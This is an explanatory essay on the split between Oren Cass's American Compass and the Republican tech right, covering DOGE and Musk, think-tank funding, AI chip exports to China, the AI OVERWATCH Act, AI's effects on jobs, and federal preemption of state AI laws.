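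The day after Trump threatened Musk's contracts, Cass said on WNYC's *A 'New Conservative' Take* that Musk hadn't seemed to understand how government works or what it would take to reform it. Cass still wanted a leaner government and thought technologists had a lot to contribute, though their "excesses" had to go. When the host asked whether Trump's threat was authoritarian, Cass said it sounded like "two people feuding on Twitter".

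That answer overlooks the influence a president can have over donors, which matters to Cass's theory. In 2024 he had worried that rich technologists would steer the party. But Musk's companies earn billions from the government, which gives a president a way to punish him for disagreeing.

In July 2025 Musk announced that he would start his own party, the America Party. But Mead, writing in December or later, still counted him among the technology leaders in Trump's coalition. Musk was also still fighting the coalition's populists, and posted that it was "only a matter of time" before Bannon returned to prison.

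Other technologists kept their influence after Musk left. Joe Gebbia, an Airbnb co-founder who had worked on DOGE, took charge of a new National Design Studio to improve government websites (OPB, *The DOGE mindset is still central to the Trump administration's agenda*, 2025). The administration also set up the US Tech Force, a two-year program that recruits engineers to build government technology. These projects are closer to what Cass had asked of technologists, because they use skills that founders and engineers have.

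In *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, a June 2026 essay for *The New Atlantis*, the conservative critic Ehrett (2026) argued that the alliance between technologists and social conservatives had collapsed, leaving the tech industry's priorities "firmly in the driver's seat". His evidence includes the spread of online gambling and the administration's approach to AI. He called DOGE brilliant in principle because it joined conservatives' dislike of bureaucracy to the industry's frustration with red tape. The industry evidently kept its place in the party despite Musk's failure at DOGE.

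### Who pays for American Compass?

The counterattack on Cass in March 2025 came from groups that campaign for lower taxes. In a statement to Fox News, David McIntosh, president of the Club for Growth, called Cass "a paid-puppet of the left", citing American Compass's opposition to Trump's tax cuts and DOGE. Mike Palicz of Americans for Tax Reform described Cass as a former Romney staffer who was upset about lower taxes and spending, and mocked him for losing a local school board election.

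Both groups belong to the Reaganite right. They were defending Musk, but much of their quarrel with Cass predated DOGE and concerned taxes. Cass had called the 2017 tax cuts an "expensive failure", and he told WNYC that closing the deficit would require both lower spending and higher taxes, especially on high-income households.

Fox News reported that the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation supplied nearly $2 million, or 44.1 percent, of American Compass's funding from 2020 to 2023, and that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar supplied $550,000, or 11.3 percent. The percentages are approximate, since the figures imply slightly different totals, but together the two donors provided more than half of the money. Both had resisted the Trump administration, according to Fox News.

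American Compass replied that it was proud of its work on "sound fiscal stewardship" for working people. Hewlett said it funds groups across the ideological spectrum and supports American Compass for its focus on American prosperity and workers. Stoll (2026) revived the charge twenty months later in *Why Oren Cass Is the New York Times's Favorite 'Conservative' Intellectual* and added the Rockefeller Foundation to the list of donors.

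Liberal foundations may have helped Cass's ideas reach Republicans who would otherwise have heard less of them. It is fair to ask him about that funding, since he thinks Wall Street's money distorted the Republican Party. But the funding can't easily explain his views, because he published *The Once and Future Worker* two years before American Compass existed, and it has no bearing on whether he was right about DOGE. Two of the donors have technology fortunes, Omidyar's from eBay and Hewlett's from Hewlett-Packard, so Silicon Valley money has supported both sides of this dispute.

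### Vance's case for an alliance

While Cass was criticizing Musk, JD Vance was trying to persuade both factions that they needed each other. In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, Vance (2025) told Andreessen Horowitz's guests on March 18 that 40 years of government policy had failed both workers and innovators.

Vance blamed two mistaken beliefs about globalization. One was that rich countries could keep designing products while poorer countries made them. He argued that countries that manufacture products also learn to design them, because factories and designers share knowledge and employees, so the United States lost ground in both design and manufacturing. The other was that cheap labor is good for business. Vance called it a "crutch" that lets a company cut costs without inventing anything, whether it moves a factory abroad or hires low-wage immigrants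 at home. He argued that expensive labor makes companies invest in better machines, which can help workers earn more.

This argument appeals to the companies in that room, many of which make physical products. Tariffs and scarce labor could push them to build advanced factories in the United States, which is what Cass wants. The argument has less appeal for a cryptocurrency firm. It also depends on technology making workers more valuable without replacing too many of them. Vance cited the cash machine, which he said had left banks with more customer service workers than before, doing better-paid and more interesting work. One example can't establish that other technologies will have the same effect. Among those technologies, Cass and the tech right disagree most about AI.

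Vance acknowledged the cultural gap with a story from his days as an investor. At a dinner in 2016 or 2017, he asked a technology executive what would replace the sense of purpose people get from work. The executive answered, "Digital, fully immersive gaming." Vance worried, much as Cass does, that money can't make up for the loss of a job.

Vance agreed less with Cass on taxes. He promised to make the 2017 tax cuts permanent and to offer larger deductions for research and new factories. His proposed alliance therefore gave technologists and Reaganites something they wanted, while Cass got tariffs and immigration limits.

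On June 3, 2025, the week of Trump's break with Musk, Vance spoke with Cass at American Compass's anniversary gala. He said the group had influenced his thinking and that of several others in the administration, according to Roll Call's *JD Vance Attends the American Compass Anniversary Gala* (2025). Cass asked him to define the wider project behind the administration's trade policy. Technology investors could have accepted most of his answer. Vance said he wanted ordinary people who work hard to have a good life, and he blamed about 50 years of stagnant productivity on the loss of industry, too little investment in technology, and limits on energy production.

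The two sides kept talking. In August 2025 Cass debated tariffs with the commentator Noah Smith and Erik Torenberg, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, on the firm's podcast, in *Oren Cass & Noah Smith Debate the True Impact of Tariffs* (2025). Andreessen himself did not take part.

### Cass's plan for the party after Trump

The Republicans lost the November 2026 midterm elections heavily. Bannon told *The New York Times* that the party was in a "civil war" (quoted in Stephens, 2026, *What's the point of the Republican Party?*). In the same newspaper on November 11, Cass had described the sides as "two very distinct groups", the Reaganites and the New Right. He disclosed that American Compass was founded to help develop the New Right's ideas.

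In passages quoted in *If Only the "New Right" Actually Existed* (Longman, 2026), Cass writes that markets spread prosperity only when companies can profit from serving the public interest. His New Right would strengthen unions and make employers bargain with workers. It would reduce the deficit and protect Social Security, raising taxes if necessary, and expand vocational education so that young people could find good work near home. It regards Trumpism as "transitional".

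Cass divides the coalition into Reaganites and the New Right, which leaves the tech right without a camp of its own. He assigns some of its causes, such as cryptocurrency, to the Reaganites. But he also complains that engineers can earn more from financial speculation or addictive apps for children than from "useful products and services". This suggests that a company building useful machines in American factories could find a place in the New Right, much as Andreessen's manifesto had in 2024, but not one that profits from compulsive scrolling.

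Musk doesn't fit the scheme well. He builds cars and rockets in American factories, yet he also led the cuts that Cass criticized and wants more skilled immigration. Cass accuses the Reaganites of wanting more "exploitable workers flooding the low end of the labor market", but Musk was asking for skilled workers in the H-1B dispute.

Stoll, writing in the conservative *Washington Free Beacon*, called Cass's essay advocacy presented as analysis and accused him of posing a false choice. He also disputed Cass's claim that Reaganites have been hostile to unions. Stephens divides the party differently, between a politics of resentment and one of aspiration. He associates tariffs with resentment, although he grants that China competes unfairly.

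Ponnuru and Longman ask whether Cass's New Right exists outside his essay. In a passage Longman quotes, Ponnuru doubts that anyone could say "with a straight face" that Republicans had become more fiscally responsible or more eager to fight vice under Trump. Longman would welcome a pro-labor faction on the right, but he doubts that many Republicans in the next Congress will join the Democratic majorities to support unions, or vote to raise taxes on the rich to protect benefits and cut the deficit.

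Cass does have allies in office. Besides Vance and Rubio, Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton gave American Compass's program early support, according to Jacobin's *The Many Contradictions of a Conservative Labor Movement*. In June 2025, Cass was encouraged that Hawley objected to some spending cuts and that Representative Chip Roy was open to a higher corporate tax rate. But the party voted against Cass's position on taxes, the issue where he differs most sharply from the Reaganites, and that July Trump signed a bill that made most of the expiring 2017 tax cuts permanent.

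Cass is hopeful about younger Republicans. The Washington Examiner reported that he argues people under 40 tend to share his views and expects the party to change as they become central to it. Longman hopes a candidate will take up those ideas in the 2028 presidential primaries, which would test their support among Republican voters.

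## Where do Cass and the tech right part on AI chips, jobs and regulation?

Cass and the technologists around Trump agree that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI. They disagree most sharply over whether American companies should sell China advanced chips. Developers need these chips to train AI models and to run them for users, and Chinese factories can't make enough for either purpose.

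### Two reversals on chip exports

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed the H20 for China to perform just below the limits in US export controls. The Trump administration announced a ban on H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed it in July. In December it said it would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200 and a rival chip from AMD (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*).

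The Commerce Department published the detailed rule in January 2026. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse licenses for these chips, but now they would decide case by case. Exporters must certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers have checks to keep the chips away from the military. Sales of each chip to China can't exceed half of its US sales, and the Treasury collects a 25 percent tariff.

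Sacks, then the White House AI czar, made the strategic case for the change. He thought strict controls had backfired by handing the Chinese market to local chipmakers such as Huawei and depriving American companies of revenue. He argued that if Chinese AI systems ran on American chips, the United States would keep some leverage over them, and China would have less reason to build its own chips.

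Cass attacked the policy before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on January 14, 2026. He opened by saying that advanced computing power is essential to the AI era and that denying it to adversaries is a matter of national security, then said he had copied those words from the administration's own AI Action Plan.

Cass's main argument was that the United States could produce powerful chips in much larger numbers than China, whose chips were at least a generation behind American and allied ones. He cited estimates that export controls had helped the United States build a fivefold advantage in total computing capacity. Supply was also tight, with Nvidia repeatedly calling itself "sold out" and the industry short of high-bandwidth memory and chip-packaging capacity. Cass concluded that sending chips to China would strengthen its technology companies and leave American companies with fewer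 chips.

### Would American chips replace Huawei's?

Sacks's case depends on American chips taking sales away from Chinese chipmakers. Khawam writes that the January rule would let China buy nearly 900,000 chips equivalent to the H200, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The table uses those figures, rounded, to show how much computing power China would add under different assumptions.

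| If American chips replace... | Chinese-made | Imported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No sales allowed** | 450,000 | 0 | 450,000 |
| **Every Chinese chip** | 0 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| **Half of Chinese chips** | 225,000 | 900,000 | 1,125,000 |
| **No Chinese chips** | 450,000 | 900,000 | 1,350,000 |

Even if Chinese customers gave up local chips entirely, which is the best case for Sacks, China would gain twice as much computing power as it would without the sales. The last row is more realistic because Chinese companies have said they want millions of chips, so Huawei could probably sell everything it makes. Beijing has also reportedly required companies to buy domestic chips alongside imports.

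Sacks could still be right in the longer run. Engineers who write their software for Nvidia's chips may find it hard to switch, and Washington could later threaten to cut off the supply. But China's government knows this. It told companies not to buy the H20 and to pause orders for the H200, although some analysts saw that as bargaining for better terms. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association told state media that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better."

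Cass was less fair to the other side when he called the industry's arguments "contradictory to nonsensical". He complained that the industry sometimes predicts permanent American dominance and sometimes says China is catching up so fast that companies may as well profit now. But different people can make those arguments without any of them contradicting themselves. Sacks's position is consistent, even if the numbers are evidence against it.

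Cass also thought the policy had changed under the influence of executives who treated China as a partner and put "short-term profit" ahead of America's interests. His main example was Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had said that "China hawk" should be a "badge of shame". There is some evidence of corporate influence. An earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. It passed the Senate, but Congress left it out of the final defense bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. But White House officials may have opposed the bill because they believed Sacks's argument.

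### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Cass asked Congress to take back control of AI chip exports by passing the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill by Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee. American Compass endorsed the bill as "how America First policy looks". David Sacks opposed it, and replied "Correct" when someone on X described it as an assault on presidential authority.

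This is the closest Cass and Sacks came to a direct clash over AI, but neither was addressing the other. Cass's opening statement named Huang, not Sacks, and Sacks was responding to somebody else's post. Cass talked mostly about what the chips would do for China, while Sacks's reply was about who gets to decide.

The bill uses a procedure from the law on arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before licensing chips like the H200 for China, and Congress could pass a resolution to block the sale. That power is limited, because Congress would need enough votes to override a veto. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s, and none has stopped a sale. Notification would mainly force the administration to defend its decisions in public.

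Other parts of the bill would have more effect. They would cancel existing licenses and ban sales of any chip more powerful than the H200, including Nvidia's best Blackwell chips. They would also ban new chips that matched the H200's processing power, so Nvidia couldn't design another chip to stay under the limit, as it had with the H20.

Just before the committee voted, about a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar attacks on the bill, two of which shared a typo. One was Laura Loomer, who had accused technology executives during the H-1B dispute of enriching themselves. Several of the accounts had ties to a public relations firm, but nobody has established who paid for the campaign, if anyone did. Mast blamed Nvidia, which has not confirmed any connection.

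The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on January 21, 2026. As of early March, it had not advanced further in the House, and Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had announced plans for a Senate version.

The technology industry was divided as well. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared selling these chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He also had a commercial reason to object, because AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips, while chipmakers profit from selling to those companies.

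### China's shortage of chips

Evidence from early 2026 supports Cass's argument from scale. In March, Khawam wrote that Chinese developers were short of computing power, and that Huawei's Ascend chips were well behind Nvidia's in both performance and production volume. At a summit hosted by Tsinghua University in January, Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of this shortage. Alibaba is a likely buyer of American chips, so it has a reason to stress how much it needs them.

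Sacks was right that China wants to replace American chips with its own, but he also needs evidence that exports would slow this down. Beijing's reported requirement to buy domestic chips alongside imports suggests they would not, because it guarantees Chinese chipmakers some customers even when American chips are on sale.

As long as Chinese developers are short of chips, imports will mostly add to China's total supply. Sacks's argument would be stronger if Chinese factories could meet domestic demand, because American chipmakers would then have to take customers from Huawei.

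### Will AI take people's jobs?

Cass and the tech right are much closer on whether AI will cause mass unemployment. In April 2026 Andreessen posted that "the 'AI job loss' narratives are all fake" and predicted that higher productivity would raise demand and produce a "massive jobs boom" (quoted in Baron Public Affairs' *Not the AI Revolution You Are Looking For*, 2026). His firm, a16z, published a longer version of this argument, *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, which attributes the fear to the "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Musk objected to a similar "fixed pie" belief in the H-1B dispute.

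Cass had already rejected the same fallacy in American Compass' *Two Cheers for Automation*, which uses data from mid-2025. He argues that American workers have suffered from too little new technology. Manufacturing productivity had fallen over the previous decade, and factories in Germany, Japan, Korea and China used robots more heavily than American ones. The essay criticizes "techno-optimism" without naming Andreessen, and Andreessen's post was not a reply to Cass.

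To put the forecasts in proportion, Cass calculates what it would take for AI to "destroy" half of all jobs over 25 years, meaning that half as many workers could produce everything the economy makes today. Output per worker would have to double, which requires growth of only 2.8 percent a year. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but it is far below the 10 percent growth that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has proposed as proof of transformative AI. The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to add between a quarter and half of a percentage point to annual growth.

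Cass argues that change would be gradual because companies take years to reorganize around a new technology, and most jobs combine tasks that a machine can do with others that it can't. A truck may drive itself between cities, for example, but someone still has to unload it and stock the shelves. Its former driver might supervise several trucks from a control center, earn more and get home for dinner.

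In the same essay, Cass also dismissed what AI could do at the time. He called the AI revolution "froth without impact" and said that assuming it had no effect on anything came closest to an accurate prediction. He cited, among other evidence, a study by the evaluation group METR, which found that programmers tended to be less productive when they used AI.

That study tested tools from early 2025, so its result is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

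Cass's forecast about employment has held up better than his view of the technology. *The Economist* estimated in September 2026 that AI had created about a million American jobs and destroyed about 200,000 (cited in Burgess, 2026, *Young people should be optimistic about AI*). The net gain of 800,000, about half a percent of US employment, somewhat supports Andreessen's prediction but is not yet a massive boom. The estimate covers only the effects so far, and the technology is changing quickly.

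Most Americans are more worried than either man about AI's effect on jobs. In June 2026, 71 percent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, and only 5 percent expected more jobs, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago*.

### Who gets the gains?

A hypothetical factory can show where Cass and Andreessen differ. It employs 100 people at $200 a day, and new software lets each of them make twice as much. If customers want no more than before, the factory needs only 50 workers. If lower prices double orders, all 100 keep their jobs, and the company has perhaps an extra $10,000 a day after paying for the software and materials. It could share that money among the workers, raising their pay to $300 a day, or the owners could keep it all.

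Andreessen's post is about the number of orders and jobs. Cass cares about those too, but he doesn't think workers can count on a share of the $10,000 unless they have the power to demand it. His main historical example is Britain's Industrial Revolution, when early factories raised output enormously while life expectancy fell and textile mills filled with children, many of them unpaid. In his account, good factory jobs for adults came only after the government regulated labor. He contrasts this with the United States in the mid-20th century, when unions were strong and wages rose along with productivity.

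The American example is less convincing than the British one. Unions were strong in those decades, but American manufacturers also faced little foreign competition after World War II, so it is hard to tell how much of the wage growth came from bargaining. Cass's essay also contains a counterexample. He says computers made lawyers, financial professionals and programmers more valuable and created many more jobs for them. Few of these people belonged to unions, but employers competed for their skills. The tech right could reply that a jobs boom would make employers compete for other workers too.

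Cass would accept part of that reply, because he thinks a shortage of workers gives them power. This is one reason he wants tariffs and limits on immigration, which make it harder for companies to look abroad for cheaper labor. He told Bateman and listeners in February 2026 that companies that want to earn big profits in America should have to do so by "employing Americans". He doesn't trust demand for workers to create enough pressure on its own, so he would add worker organizations and employment rules.

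Workers seem to share his doubts about who will benefit. In a June 2026 Ipsos survey commissioned by the progressive group Groundwork Collaborative, 51 percent said AI at work would only or mostly benefit owners and executives, while 6 percent said it would mostly benefit workers (*AI at Work*, 2026). The survey measured expectations, not AI's effect on pay so far.

### How fast is too fast?

In a discussion American Compass published alongside the essay, Cass asked whether the government should ever slow AI down. He compared AI to globalization, which some economists now think the country should have adopted more gradually to give workers time to adjust.

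Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said AI had reached in two years the level of adoption that took the internet five. But he wanted better data on which jobs AI was affecting before anyone considered regulation. He worried that rules meant to slow adoption would pile up and become hard to remove, as he thinks they have in nuclear power. Matt Sigelman, who runs the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, added that slowing down would put American companies at a disadvantage against China.

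Clark said he might support stronger measures, depending on how much money AI makes and how many workers it still needs. If a company spends a dollar on AI and earns $5, with plenty of people involved in the work, he said, the economy stays fairly normal. If it earns $100 and needs almost nobody, the government might have to tax automation or subsidize displaced workers. Clark is therefore more open to intervention than Andreessen, although his company would have more to lose from such a tax than most.

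Chris Griswold, the policy director of American Compass, favored giving workers a say in how companies use AI. He pointed to research suggesting that companies with workers on their boards make larger and smarter investments. In line with Cass's working hypothesis, he rejected letting AI replace workers and then compensating them.

Bargaining power is most useful when employers still need workers. If AI could do nearly all of a job at very low cost, a union that threatened to strike would have little leverage. So Cass's program depends on his belief that AI will spread slowly and leave people with plenty to do. He asked the right question about speed in the discussion, but he doesn't explain in the essay or the later podcast what he would do if he were wrong about it.

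### One rulebook or fifty?

The tech right's main domestic demand has been preemption, a federal law that would override state laws on AI. Sacks has argued for a single national rulebook, partly to protect the American lead over China. Without one, a start-up that sells the same product in every state might have to meet 50 different sets of definitions, tests and reporting requirements. Large companies can afford the lawyers more easily than small ones, which is why the issue also matters to investors like Andreessen.

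The argument for blocking state AI laws is strongest when the federal government offers rules of its own. In 2025 Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years without first agreeing on a national standard. They put the ban in Trump's tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, quotes the objection that Congress "can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" before a federal framework exists. It adds that a new attempt outside a budget bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, and so some Democratic support.

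Trump tried again in November 2025, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and on December 11 he signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" one. The order also provided for a recommendation that Congress pass a law overriding state rules, according to the AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*. WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation in Washington, has observed that preemption will still require a compromise between the parties.

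In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would create a national framework and override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

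Neither Cass nor American Compass appears to have taken a public position on preemption. Cass's other views don't show which side he would take, because he wants both a strong national economic policy and more protection from addictive technology, and a federal law could help or hurt either cause depending on its provisions.

Other conservatives have been more skeptical of the technology industry. *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (Nicastro, 2026) describes a camp of religious and populist "Skeptics" who worry about jobs, children and the power of a small elite. Nicastro counts among them Senator Josh Hawley, an early supporter of American Compass's program, and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. He finds their proposals on labor vague, but Cass has been more specific.

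By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The fight over state AI laws continued at the end of November. The privacy group EPIC, which had contested every federal attempt to preempt them since the previous December, argued that no president or agency could erase those laws (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*).
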